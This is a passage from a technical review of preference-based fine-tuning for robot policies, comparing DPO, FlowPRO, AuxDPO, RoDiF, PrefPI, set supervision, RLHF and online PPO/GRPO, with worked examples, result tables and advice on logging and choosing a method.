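*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed that preference training can make a language model less likely to give the preferred answer, even when the training data consist of one prompt and two one-word answers. A small model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. Because "No" and "Never" are similar, training that lowers the probability of "Never" also lowers the probability of "No". In a more realistic test, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected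 answers fall on test data as well as on the training pairs.

Continuous actions make the problem worse. Suppose people prefer a grasp at 0 cm to one that is 1 cm further right. The policy is a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation of 1 cm, and the reference policy's mean is halfway between the two grasps, at 0.5 cm. At β = 1, moving the mean to 0 cm gives a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47. Moving it further left lowers the loss further. At a mean of −9.5 cm, the implicit rewards are −45 and −55, the loss is again 0.00005, and the robot closes its fingers nearly 10 cm from the grasp people wanted, a movement nobody demonstrated. A language model that becomes less likely to give the preferred answer must still choose words from a fixed vocabulary, but a robot will try to carry out almost any list of numbers. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, one second of movement for two arms was a list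 of 1,000 numbers.

For flow-matching policies, the likelihood surrogate adds a further bias. The implicit reward is (β/2)(ℓ_ref − ℓ_θ), where ℓ_ref and ℓ_θ are the flow-matching losses of the reference and trained policies. These losses can't fall below zero, so with β = 3.5 and a reference loss of 0.20, the preferred action's reward can't exceed 0.35. The rejected action's reward has no lower limit, so any large margin has to come from making the network's predictions worse for that action. Because the weights are shared, predictions for the preferred action may also get worse.

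One remedy is to choose pairs that differ more. Razin and colleagues scored the similarity of each pair using an expression like the one above, with the network's internal representations in place of the gradients. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the drop in refusals more effectively than adding an imitation term to the loss. This is harder to recommend for robots, because the policy needs to learn from some pairs that are nearly identical, such as a movement that inserts a plug into its socket and one that misses by a millimetre.

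### How FlowPRO holds the rewards in place

Guo and colleagues trace the problem to a term that is hidden in the DPO loss. For a pair with margin Δ = r⁺ − r⁻,

−log σ(Δ) = −Δ/2 − ½[ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

The term −Δ/2 pushes the two rewards apart with constant force. The rest of the loss pulls them back together, more strongly as the gap grows. This second part doesn't depend on which response people preferred, so it could also be computed for unlabelled responses. If it were computed for every pair of possible responses, two labelled responses with rewards of −100 and −110 would make the loss very large, because their rewards would be far from all the others. Standard DPO computes it only for the labelled pairs, so both rewards can drift.

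Nobody can compute the term for every possible response, so Guo and colleagues merge all the unlabelled ones into a single "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses. Their loss also accepts unpaired good and bad examples, and they report that a language model trained with 100 bad examples for every good one did about as well as one trained on balanced data.

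FlowPRO adapts this idea to flow-matching policies. In a continuous space, any single exact action has zero probability, so all the other actions together have a probability of 1 under both the policy and the reference. The hyper response therefore has an implicit reward of log 1 = 0, and comparing each labelled action with it pulls that action's reward towards zero. The full loss is

L = λ_PRO (C + R) + λ_SFT · I

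C = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

R = −½ Σ [ log σ(r) + log σ(−r) ], summed over r = r⁺ and r = r⁻

I = ℓ_θ(s,a⁺)

The contrastive term C is the DPO loss. The proximal regulariser R is smallest when both rewards are zero and grows as either reward moves away from zero. The imitation term I is the ordinary flow-matching loss on the preferred action. Wu and colleagues used β = 3.5, λ_PRO = 1/3 and λ_SFT = 1 for every task.

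| r⁺ | r⁻ | C | R | C + R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| 0.76 | −0.76 | 0.20 | 1.53 | 1.73 |
| −100 | −110 | 0.00005 | 105 | 105 |

If training could set the two rewards freely, C + R would be lowest in the middle row. The regulariser therefore also stops the gap from widening forever when the labels for a pair always agree. C + R should start at 2.08 and fall only slightly, so a flat curve does not mean that training has failed.

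This loss uses a flow-matching surrogate instead of true probability densities, so it isn't exact, although Wu and colleagues call it that. R is better understood as a sensible penalty on drift.

The imitation term, I, is included because R only keeps the preferred action near its old likelihood and does little to teach the policy that action. C has no effect on demonstrations, so only R and I apply there. Once the policy reproduces a demonstrated action better than the reference does, R opposes I, but with these settings it can cancel at most 58% of the imitation gradient (⅓ × 3.5/2).

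### What each term contributes

Wu and colleagues tested variants of the loss on a packing task in which a two-armed robot inserts two cosmetics containers into a holder. They fine-tuned for one round with each variant. In "unfamiliar" starts, the objects were in areas that the demonstrations never covered.

| Loss | Success, familiar starts | Success, unfamiliar starts |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 94% | 91% |
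| Without imitation | 88% | 81% |
| Imitation alone | 90% | 75% |
| DPO and imitation | 87% | 70% |
| DPO alone | 13% | 5% |

With 100 trials per figure, we can't distinguish the full loss from imitation alone when the policy begins from familiar starts. They differ clearly, by 16 points, from unfamiliar starts, where a policy trained only on good examples has no information about which nearby movements fail.

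Adding plain DPO to imitation did not help. The logged implicit rewards show that the imitation term held up r⁺, the reward of the preferred action, while r⁻, the reward of the rejected action, kept falling without limit. The margin between them looked like successful training throughout, because it grows as r⁻ falls. The imitation term keeps only the preferred action likely, and pushing the rejected action down this far also degrades the movements the robot makes.

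With DPO alone, r⁺ itself fell to around −100. At β = 3.5, this means the flow-matching loss on the preferred actions rose by about 57. For comparison, a network that always predicted zero velocity would have a loss of about 2, if the code averages the error over the numbers in a chunk and scales those numbers to unit variance.

The policy did collapse, but this test was unusually unfavorable to DPO. Many training examples were demonstrations or stretches of the operator's correction, in which the preferred and rejected actions were identical. These examples contribute no gradient under plain DPO, so nothing in the data helped the policy retain what it had already learned. Other robot policies have been trained with plain DPO without collapsing. Liu's π₀.₅ kept its near-perfect success rate, and the clothes-folding robots did about as well as with imitation. Fewer steps or a smaller learning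 rate might have prevented the collapse here.

### FlowPRO against other methods

In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of collection and training on four tasks. Each round used the previous round's policy as the reference. DAgger, the simplest baseline, adds the operators' corrections to the demonstrations and trains by imitation again. A "buffered" version keeps the corrections separate and gives them a fixed, large share of every batch, as FlowPRO does. Corrections make up 80% of each batch in the first round; after that, new corrections make up 70% and old ones 15%. The other two baselines are TPO and advantage conditioning, which RECAP uses. The results below are for π₀.₅.

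| Method | Packing cosmetics | Capping a pen | Plugging in USB | Packing a pencil case | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 86% | 86% | 82% | 85% | 85% |
| Buffered DAgger | 93% | 92% | 89% | 87% | 90% |
| Advantage conditioning | 92% | 94% | 93% | 88% | 92% |
| TPO | 95% | 93% | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| FlowPRO | 99% | 99% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

FlowPRO beat its closest rival by two to five points on each task, and by similar margins when the researchers repeated the experiments with the older π₀. It led in all eight comparisons, which is convincing even though any single lead could be chance. However, nearly half of its advantage over DAgger comes from how the batches are composed. Buffered DAgger, which changes the batches but uses no preference loss, gained more than five points, and a developer can make that change in an afternoon.

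The comparison is limited because Wu and colleagues used a single robot platform and implemented the rival methods themselves. Their TPO uses FlowPRO's loss with rewards summed over a trajectory instead of the original method's DPO loss, so it tests the effect of labelling whole trajectories but provides little evidence about GRAPE. Their version of advantage conditioning has no value function and treats every action on a corrected stretch as good. The main evidence for the regulariser is the ablation, which covers one task after one round. The reference changes each round, so the regulariser limits the policy's drift within a round but not over all three.

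### When the policy cannot express the reward

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over actions. A real network has a limited number of weights, and changing the probability of one action also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this limitation can make DPO fail even with perfect optimisation and unlimited labels that reflect true preferences.

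Their example, which has three responses and a policy with one adjustable number, θ, can be applied to the mug. The rim, body and handle grasps have values of 0, 1 and 2 as before, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to 1, exp(θ) and exp(−θ). At the start, θ is 0 and all three grasps are equally likely. Raising θ makes the body grasp more likely and the handle grasp less likely, and no setting of θ makes both more likely than the rim grasp.

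Now suppose nearly all comparisons are between the body and the rim. People prefer the body 73% of the time. DPO matches that rate at β = 1 by setting θ = 1, which makes the handle, the best grasp, the least likely. If most comparisons are between the body and the handle instead, DPO sets θ = −0.5 and the handle becomes the most likely.

| Most comparisons are between | Rim | Body | Handle | Average value |
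|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before fine-tuning) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Body and rim | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Body and handle | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| All three pairs equally | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 1.17 |
| (RLHF with an accurate reward model) | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 1.42 |

In the second row, fine-tuning has reversed the true order of the two best grasps and left the robot performing worse than before, even though every label was honest. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, DPO picks the reward closest to the true one among those the policy can express, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The weights matter only when the policy can't express the true reward, and then they determine which reward DPO picks. RLHF avoids this problem because its reward model is a separate network that can learn all three values, which the policy then maximises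 as well as it can.

The Gaussian hand is another case of misspecification. If only the mean of a Gaussian can move and its spread is fixed, the implicit reward always rises or falls steadily from left to right, so it can't be highest in the middle. If all the rejected grasps lie to the right of the good one, training pushes the hand left indefinitely. If half lie 1 cm to its left and half 1 cm to its right, the two pushes cancel and the hand stays at 0.5 cm, where it started. FlowPRO's regulariser would limit the size of such errors but not correct their direction.

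Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, gives every labelled action an extra adjustable number, δ, that absorbs the part of the reward the policy can't express:

L = −E[ log σ( r⁺ − r⁻ + δ⁺ − δ⁻ ) ] + λ ‖ E[ δ · ∇log μ(a|s) ] ‖²

Without the second term, the δs could fit all the labels and the policy would learn nothing. The penalty allows only adjustments that would leave the best policy under RLHF unchanged (to a close approximation, if β is large). In the example, this forces the δs of the body and the handle to be equal. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 then split into an adjustment of 1.5 for both grasps and θ = −0.5, and the robot takes the handle 51% of the time whichever pair dominates the data. The comparisons must still link all three grasps, because no loss function can recover the value of a handle that nobody has judged. At β = 1 the approximation is poor, so the result is also well short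 of the RLHF row.

Training Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data with AuxDPO raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, from 25% to 39%, while DPO raised it to 27%. All the experiments on real models used language models. For a large robot policy, AuxDPO's penalty needs the gradient of the reference's log-likelihood for each labelled action, and diffusion and flow-matching policies provide only a surrogate for that log-likelihood. Spreading the comparisons evenly over the kinds of behaviour that matter is much easier than computing this penalty and would have prevented the reversal in the example.

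### When some labels are wrong

Operators get tired, press the wrong button or change their minds. The Bradley–Terry model allows for disagreement when two actions are nearly equal, but not for an operator who marks a clearly better run as worse. DPO is sensitive to such errors because it gives more weight to pairs whose labels contradict the policy's ranking. If two of ten pairs have flipped labels and the policy ranks all ten correctly with a margin of 5, each correct label has a weight of 0.007 in the gradient and each flipped label 0.993. The two errors together outweigh the eight correct labels by a factor of 37, and a large network can memorize each of them.

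Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, make each label a vote that counts for at most 1. They estimate an upper limit γ on the share of wrong labels and ask the policy to satisfy only the remaining share:

V = σ(Δ/α), L = −log σ( ( ΣV − ν(1 − γ)N ) / α )

Here Δ is the margin of a pair as in DPO, N is the number of votes, α is a temperature and ν is a constant close to 1. In the example with ten pairs, α = ν = 1 and γ = 0.3, the target is seven votes. The policy already has 7.96, so the loss is low. A vote's influence is largest near a margin of zero and shrinks in both directions. A flipped label with a margin of −5 therefore has the same weight as a correct one with a margin of 5, and the eight correct labels outweigh the two flipped ones.

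The drawback of this robustness is that the method also ignores correct labels that are hard for the policy to learn, because it can't distinguish them from wrong ones. It also treats every disagreement as an error, so it discards the information disagreement carries about how much better one action is than another. It suits questions with a definite answer, such as which side of an obstacle the robot should pass.

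To calculate Δ for a diffusion policy, Vatsa and colleagues store every denoising step that produced an action. Each step has a simple Gaussian likelihood, so they don't need a surrogate, but the runs must come from the policy itself, not human demonstrations. They label whole runs, then compare each action in the better run with the action at the same position in the worse one. These actions were usually taken in different states, so the constants Z(s) don't cancel.

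RoDiF tested its method on five simulated tasks that a pretrained policy could do in several ways. For each task, it chose one way as preferred, paired every run that used it with every run that didn't, and flipped a random share of the preference labels. The table shows how often the robot used the preferred way.

| Task | Before | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
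| Pushing two blocks | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
| Sorting blocks | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| Positioning a box | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Stacking blocks | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% |

The flipped labels did little harm when voting was used. Plain DPO with the same set-up did about as well without flipped labels but got worse as their share rose, which is the best evidence that the voting works. Task success mostly stayed within a few points of its starting level, though on the pushing task it fell from 58% to between 53% and 56%.

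A second comparison, with three other preference losses, is weaker evidence about the effect of noise than Vatsa and colleagues suggest. It covers only the obstacle task. The policy trained with CPO, the strongest of the three, used the preferred side 69% of the time with clean labels and 71% with 30% flipped, so the noise did not hurt it either. RoDiF led CPO by 19 points on clean data and by 13 on the noisiest.

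Random flips are also the easiest kind of labeling error to tolerate. In the obstacle task, each of the 20 preferred runs appears in 20 pairs. With 30% of labels flipped, the chance that a given run loses most of its comparisons is under 2%, so the data as a whole still show clearly which runs people preferred. But a person who misjudges a run would probably misjudge it in every pair, and those errors wouldn't average out. On two tasks, the researchers also chose γ using the true noise level, which a developer wouldn't know. On the other three, a fixed γ of 0.45 worked at every noise level they tried. When γ was raised to 0.8, the method discarded valid labels.

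### What to log

Developers can't detect most of these failures from the loss alone, so they should keep some pairs out of training and record r⁺ and r⁻ on them separately. Either value alone can be misleading, as r⁺ was when imitation kept it from falling while r⁻ diverged.

The policy's distance from the reference policy shows drift on actions that don't appear in any preference pair. For a token-based policy, this distance is the KL divergence. For a flow-matching policy, the KL divergence takes a lot of compute, but it is easy to start both networks from the same noise in the same state and measure the distance between the resulting actions. For a robot that carries mugs, an average distance of a few millimetres is normal, while ten centimetres is a reason to check how the robot is behaving.

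Success has to be measured in real or simulated runs, with familiar and unfamiliar starts counted separately. In the packing task, imitation alone looked almost as good as the full loss until the objects moved. About 100 runs of each kind are enough to distinguish a 91% success rate from a 75% one, but with 20 runs that difference could easily be due to chance.

| What the log shows | Likely failure | What to change |
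|---|---|---|
| First loss is not 0.693 (DPO) or 2.08 (FlowPRO's C + R) | A bug, often different noise for policy and reference | Fix the code before training |
| r⁺ and r⁻ both fall far below zero while the margin grows | Both actions are becoming unlikely | Return to an earlier checkpoint; add the proximal regulariser and an imitation term |
| r⁺ stays near or above zero and r⁻ keeps falling | Runaway on the rejected action, which imitation alone does not stop | Add the regulariser to the rejected action as well |
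| Both rewards stay near zero and behaviour does not change | Updates too weak, or β too large for the scale of the surrogate | Retune β; check that the two actions in a pair really differ |
| Distance from the reference grows while success falls | Over-optimisation, as in the traffic experiments with DPA-OMF | Stop earlier; raise β; collect more pairs |
| Success holds from familiar starts and drops from unfamiliar ones | The policy has learned the corrections but not what to avoid nearby | Add rejected actions and pairs from more starting states |
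| Margins are good for common kinds of pair and wrong for rare ones, or a different mix of pairs reverses the ranking | Misspecification | Balance the comparisons; use a more expressive policy; try AuxDPO |
| Training loss falls, ranking of held-out pairs gets worse, and a few pairs dominate the gradient | Wrong labels | Have somebody review those pairs; use a loss that caps each label's influence, such as RoDiF's |

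## Choosing between direct fine-tuning and its alternatives

Fine-tuning with a direct preference loss is one of several ways to improve a pretrained policy. A developer can also train the policy to imitate an operator's corrections, train it with labels showing which recorded actions were good, learn a reward and optimise the policy for it, or train the robot by trial and error with an existing reward. Researchers who propose one of these methods usually find that it beats the others, so the most informative experiments start from the same policy and train it with each method on the same data.

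### Five methods, one set of recordings

In *RedFlow*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on LIBERO, with DPO among the methods. They started from a π₀ policy that had been trained on few demonstrations and succeeded 56% of the time. For each of the four task sets, they recorded 1,536 of the policy's attempts, good and bad, and trained every method on these recordings alone. They then tested each final policy on 500 attempts per task set.

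All the methods learned from the same score. A pretrained network estimated from the camera images how far the task had progressed. An action chunk's score was the progress gained around it, plus a bonus if the attempt succeeded or minus the same amount if it failed. The methods used the score differently:

- AWR is weighted regression: it imitates every chunk, with a weight of exp(score/3).
- IQL and CQL are value-based. They treat the score as a reward and train a critic on it. CQL also lowers the critic's estimates for actions outside the recordings.
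- DPO prefers a chunk with a positive score to one with a negative score.
- RedFlow groups chunks in which the arm's position and the task's progress were similar. It pushes the policy away from bad chunks and, where a group also contains good ones, towards their weighted average. Only 12% of bad chunks had such a target.

| Task set | Before this training | DPO | CQL | IQL | AWR | RedFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
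| Spatial | 63.6% | 66.8% | 70.4% | 71.6% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Object | 61.6% | 64.8% | 63.0% | 63.4% | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| Goal | 48.6% | 51.8% | 52.6% | 55.4% | 57.8% | 71.2% |
| Long-horizon | 50.8% | 51.2% | 52.0% | 52.8% | 53.4% | 55.2% |
| Mean | 56.2% | 58.7% | 59.5% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 68.2% |

DPO gained the least, 2.5 points, which is only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference. But the set-up didn't suit DPO. The two chunks in a pair came from similar moments in the recordings rather than the same state, so the constants Z(s) did not cancel. The coefficient β was 0.3, whereas FlowPRO used 3.5 in the same formula. Converting the numerical scores into preferences also discarded information that AWR and the critics could use. The result is a good reason not to turn scores into preferences, but it is weaker evidence about how DPO performs on human comparisons.

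The table's results are also less certain than 500 attempts per cell suggest, because Yan and colleagues trained each policy only once. One of their ablations hints at how much results could vary between training runs. Without its two terms for bad chunks, RedFlow reduces to imitation with a weight of σ(score/3), so a good chunk with a score of 0.25 weighs 0.52 and a bad one with −0.25 weighs 0.48. AWR's weights for the same chunks are 1.09 and 0.92. Both methods imitate good and bad chunks almost equally, so they should produce similar policies. Their average success rates over the three task sets in the ablation were indeed close, at 65.7% and 65.3%. On Goal, however, the reduced RedFlow succeeded 70.4% of the time and AWR 57.8%, while on Spatial AWR led by 71.2% to 63.8%. The most likely explanation is random variation in training, which could also account for much of the full RedFlow's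 lead over AWR. More than half of that lead comes from Goal, where the two extra terms added less than a percentage point.

In 100 trials on each of three tasks with a real two-armed robot, the original policy succeeded 170 times out of 300, DPO 186, AWR 192 and RedFlow 224. The difference between DPO and AWR is too small to tell them apart. RedFlow's lead is too large to be explained by chance variation between trials, but it again comes from only one training run per task.

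### Reading a success rate

Suppose two policies each attempt a task 100 times, and the first succeeds 90 times and the second 94. The standard error of a success rate p over n attempts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3.0 percentage points for the first policy and 2.4 for the second. The standard error of the difference is √(3.0² + 2.4²), or 3.8 points. The 4-point gap is about one standard error, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time.

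The number of attempts needed rises steeply as the gap narrows. The figures below give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| True success rates | Attempts per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 90% and 94% | 720 |

Testing both policies from the same starting arrangements helps, because a hard arrangement then counts against both. But in the example, 100 attempts are still too few to show which policy is better. Even if the higher-scoring policy succeeded everywhere the other did and in four more cases, that could be chance, because when two equally good policies disagree in four cases, all four favor the same policy one time in eight.

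Picking the policy with the highest score also biases that score upward. If five policies each have a true success rate of 90% and each is tested on 100 attempts, the highest score will be about 93% on average. The same bias occurs when a developer tests many checkpoints and reports the best.

A fair test gives every method the same starting policy, recordings, number of labels, robot time and tuning effort, and the same number of test attempts from the same initial conditions. It also repeats the training several times, because extra test attempts can't show how much results vary between training runs. RedFlow's simulated comparison meets most of these conditions, but it doesn't repeat the training several times.

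### Imitating corrections

If an operator can take over when the robot goes wrong, the simplest option is to imitate what the operator does. Plain imitation ignores what the robot was about to do, which a preference loss would use. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this information more gently than a preference loss does. While the operator steers, the system keeps sampling the actions that the policy would have taken and saves them without executing them. This produces a good and a bad action for almost the same state without rewinding the robot.

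The pair then defines a region of acceptable actions around the operator's action. The region's radius is a fraction r of the distance between the two actions. If the policy would have moved the hand to a point 4 cm from the operator's, r = 0.1 accepts anything within 4 mm and r = 0.6 accepts anything within 2.4 cm. The algorithm samples chunks from the current policy, replaces any step outside the region with the operator's action, and trains the policy to imitate the result with the ordinary diffusion loss. The bad action only sets the size of the region, and no loss term pushes the policy away from it. The method therefore avoids the runaway divergence from rejected actions that can ruin DPO.

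Li and colleagues compared this with imitation alone and with imitation plus a DPO loss. They trained each method three times on four simulated tasks, using a program in place of the operator.

| Corrections | Set supervision | Imitation | Imitation and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 91.8% | 87.8% | 69.1% |
| Noisy | 86.5% | 71.1% | 62.1% |

With accurate corrections, adding DPO made no difference when the robot pushed a T-shaped block, but reduced success from 93% to 52% when two arms lifted an object together. The researchers suggest that ranking two chunks leaves too much of a large action space unconstrained. It is also likely that DPO did poorly because it assumes an already competent reference, whereas these policies were still learning the tasks from the corrections. The comparison also makes set supervision look slightly better than it is with noisy corrections, because the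 researchers set r to 0.1 for accurate corrections and 0.6 for noisy ones, and an operator's accuracy is rarely known in advance.

The tests on real robots did not include DPO. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one from difficult starts, set supervision succeeded in 35 of 40 trials and imitation of the same data succeeded in 23. FlowPRO also beat imitation of the same corrections. Saving the policy's own action during an intervention therefore seems worthwhile, even for a developer who begins with plain imitation, which is still the baseline that other methods should be compared against and need to outperform.

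### Conditioning on good behaviour

A policy can also learn from good and bad actions without a loss that contrasts them. In advantage conditioning, an extra input marks the good actions during imitation, and the developer sets it to "high" when the robot acts. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its VLA π\*₀.₆ this way in 2025 and called the method RECAP. Advantage conditioning needs a critic or some other rule to mark the actions, and it can learn from existing recordings. It uses an ordinary imitation loss, so it needs no likelihoods and suits flow-matching policies. In the Q-VGM and FlowPRO experiments, advantage conditioning only narrowly beat imitation, but the developers were comparing it with their own methods and had no particular reason to tune it well.

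*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to preferences, aiming to produce behaviour that the original policy almost never shows. In the experiments with π₀.₅, each round works as follows.

1. The current policy makes 30 to 50 attempts.
2. The successful attempts are ranked by preference, and the top 40% join the preferred set.
3. The policy trains on two kinds of example. With a special marker in the instruction, it imitates the preferred attempts. Without the marker, it imitates all successful attempts so far.
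4. At each denoising step, the robot computes both velocities and exaggerates the difference between them: v = v_all + w(v_preferred − v_all), with w = 5.

Suppose the robot usually lifts an object to about 15 cm and the preferred attempts average 16 cm. If both sets of heights follow bell curves of equal width, w = 1 reproduces the preferred attempts, while w = 5 centres the next round on 20 cm. People then choose among these higher attempts, and the process repeats.

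The ideal version of this rule multiplies the probability of each attempt by (p_preferred/p_all)ʷ. This is the formula for π\* with w in place of 1/β, so it can't create behaviour that has zero probability under the policy. In practice, repeated rounds and the network's generalisation move the policy further. On a real robot, the height of the object rose from 10.7 cm to 19.8 cm after three rounds, with 150 labelled attempts in total. For another preference, the time to finish the task fell from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds, also after 150 attempts. Success mostly stayed above 90%.

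Rho and colleagues also compared methods on three simulated tasks with unusual goals, giving each method the same number of labels and training it five times. DPO moved the behaviour in the right direction, but consistently less than PrefPI did. It also needed extra measures to stay stable, including a limit on the reward for making rejected actions less likely. Repeatedly imitating the best attempts barely changed the behaviour. Amplification helps when the wanted behaviour is rare, but imitating the best attempts did about as well as PrefPI when the goal was simply to succeed more often at tasks the policy already managed half the time.

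PrefPI also lowered success rates by 20 to 30 points on some simulated tasks. On one of the three comparison tasks, where the original policy made nearly identical movements every time, its success rate fell to about 30%. To test whether variety matters, the researchers trained two policies on demonstrations centred on a height of 15 cm. The policy whose demonstrations ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm reached about 24 cm with over 85% success, while the one trained on 14 to 16 cm reached about 20 cm and succeeded only half the time. A policy that has lost its variety in pretraining is therefore a poor candidate for PrefPI, as it is for DPO.

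### Learning a reward first

The classic alternative is RLHF, as in the *Bleeding Edge* study. In theory, it can produce the same policy as DPO. Both methods fit the reward that makes the observed choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. If every reward the reward model can represent corresponds to a policy the policy network can represent, and vice versa, both fits have the same optimum. With the same reference policy and β, perfect optimisation then leads to the same policy.

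The methods part when one network has more to learn than the other. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analysed this for simple models in which the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and the policy depends on a weighted sum of d_P features. With n comparisons and perfect optimisation, the error due to limited data is proportional to

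- √(d_R/n) for a reward model followed by reinforcement learning
- d_P/(βn) for DPO

leaving out constants and factors that measure how well the comparisons cover the features. In both cases, the KL penalty adds a cost that grows with β. Reward learning can avoid this cost by setting β to zero. DPO can't, because its own error would explode. Its best compromise is a β of about √(d_P/n), which makes its error proportional to √(d_P/n). If the reward has 10 features and the policy 1,000, DPO then needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

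This is a concern for robotics, since recognising a mug on a shelf is simpler than moving an arm to put it there. Nika and colleagues make a similar argument when they extend the analysis to tasks with many steps, but they assume a deterministic environment, so the extension doesn't cover cases where chance affects the labels.

DPO can have the advantage when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. The reward model's error then includes a fixed amount that more comparisons can't remove. DPO can shrink the corresponding term in its own error by lowering β as the data grow, provided that the policy can represent the target. In the mug example of Gopalan and colleagues, the policy was too simple instead, and a separate reward model would have helped.

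A neural network may fail to learn even a simple reward from a few labels. The *PrefPI* experiments included FDPP, which learns a reward and then applies PPO. With 50 labelled attempts per round, FDPP changed the movement more and succeeded more often than PrefPI on one of the three tasks with unusual goals. On another it made no meaningful progress, and it did much worse than PrefPI at raising ordinary success rates. It also used about twice as many attempts, because PPO needed new ones after each update of the reward model. Those extra attempts required no labels, which is an advantage of a reward model when attempts are easy to collect.

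### Practising online

If a reward already exists, such as a reliable test of whether the task succeeded, the robot can learn from its own attempts without any preferences. PPO and GRPO have become common choices for flow-matching policies. Both add random noise to each denoising step during the robot's attempts, which gives the step a simple likelihood, as in OVOGO. Training then makes steps from attempts that went better than expected more probable, and other steps less probable. PPO uses a critic to estimate the expected result, while GRPO uses the average result of a group of attempts.

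The likelihoods depend on the assumption that noise travels to an action in a straight line, which becomes less accurate as training proceeds. In *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies*, Wang, Wang and Zhu (2026) therefore measure how far the noisy sampler has drifted from the noise-free one used in deployment. When the gap grows too large, they pause PPO, generate actions with the current policy, and retrain it to follow a straight line from each action's starting noise to the action. They also give more weight to successes on hard tasks. With two tasks at success rates of 90% and 10%, the weights would be 0.2 for the first and 1.8 for the second, before the method's limits are applied. They report higher success rates than the baselines on simulated benchmarks.

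Online learning takes many attempts. On LIBERO's Spatial tasks, Yan and colleagues counted how many attempts each online method needed to match the 75.8% success rate that RedFlow reached with 1,536 recordings. PPO needed 13,312, GRPO needed 16,384, and DDPO, a policy-gradient method first developed for image generators, needed 24,576. At 30 seconds per attempt, PPO's total would take 111 hours of robot time, not counting resets. But an online learner can continue past that point, while a method trained on a fixed set of recordings can learn only a limited amount from them.

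Fixed data are a greater handicap in control than in language because a changed policy can reach physical states that the data don't cover. If the fine-tuned robot lifts a bowl to 20 cm but every recording stops at 11 cm, the labels contain no information about how to lower it from there. A policy with a 2% chance of leaving the recorded states in each chunk will have left them in about a third of runs after 20 chunks. A language model also drifts into unfamiliar text, but a developer can sample and label that text without resetting a physical workspace.

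The table-assembly experiment of Li and colleagues shows the value of data from the policy's own states. They started with 30 demonstrations and added either 30 more or about the same amount of correction data, collected over three rounds. Both imitation and set supervision did better with the corrections. Tightening parts took up 41% of the steps in the demonstrations but was seldom the bottleneck, while the corrections clustered around the insertions at which the robot failed. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each policy had only 20 trials. Still, several small rounds of labels are probably better than one large round.

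### Matching the method to the signal

Some comparisons that would settle the choice are missing. In these experiments, DPO's labels came from a progress network, a simulated operator or a ranking by measurements such as distance and speed. None of the studies trains both DPO and reward learning on the same human comparisons of actions from identical states on a large VLA. There is also no test of DPO against online reinforcement learning with equal robot time, and no independent comparison of DPO with advantage conditioning. The recommendations below are therefore starting points to test against plain imitation on the developer's own task.

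| Available signal | Cost of new attempts | Policy type | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator who can take over | High | Any | Imitate the corrections, with a large share of each batch, and save the policy's own actions |
| Corrections paired with the policy's own actions | High | Diffusion | Set supervision |
| Corrections after rewinding the robot | High | Flow-matching | FlowPRO |
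| Human comparisons of actions from the same state | High | Token-based | DPO with an imitation term |
| Human comparisons of actions from the same state | High | Diffusion or flow-matching | DPO with an imitation term and a proximal regulariser |
| Rankings of whole attempts, wanted behaviour common | Moderate | Any | Imitate the best attempts and collect again |
| Rankings of whole attempts, wanted behaviour rare | Moderate | Diffusion or flow-matching, with varied behaviour | PrefPI, while watching the success rate |
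| Scores or rewards in existing recordings | Too high to collect more | Any | Weighted regression, then a critic-guided method or, for flow-matching, RedFlow |
| Human comparisons, but no written reward | Low | Any | A reward model, updated each round, and reinforcement learning |
| A reliable automatic test of success | Low, as in a simulator | Any | Online PPO or GRPO |
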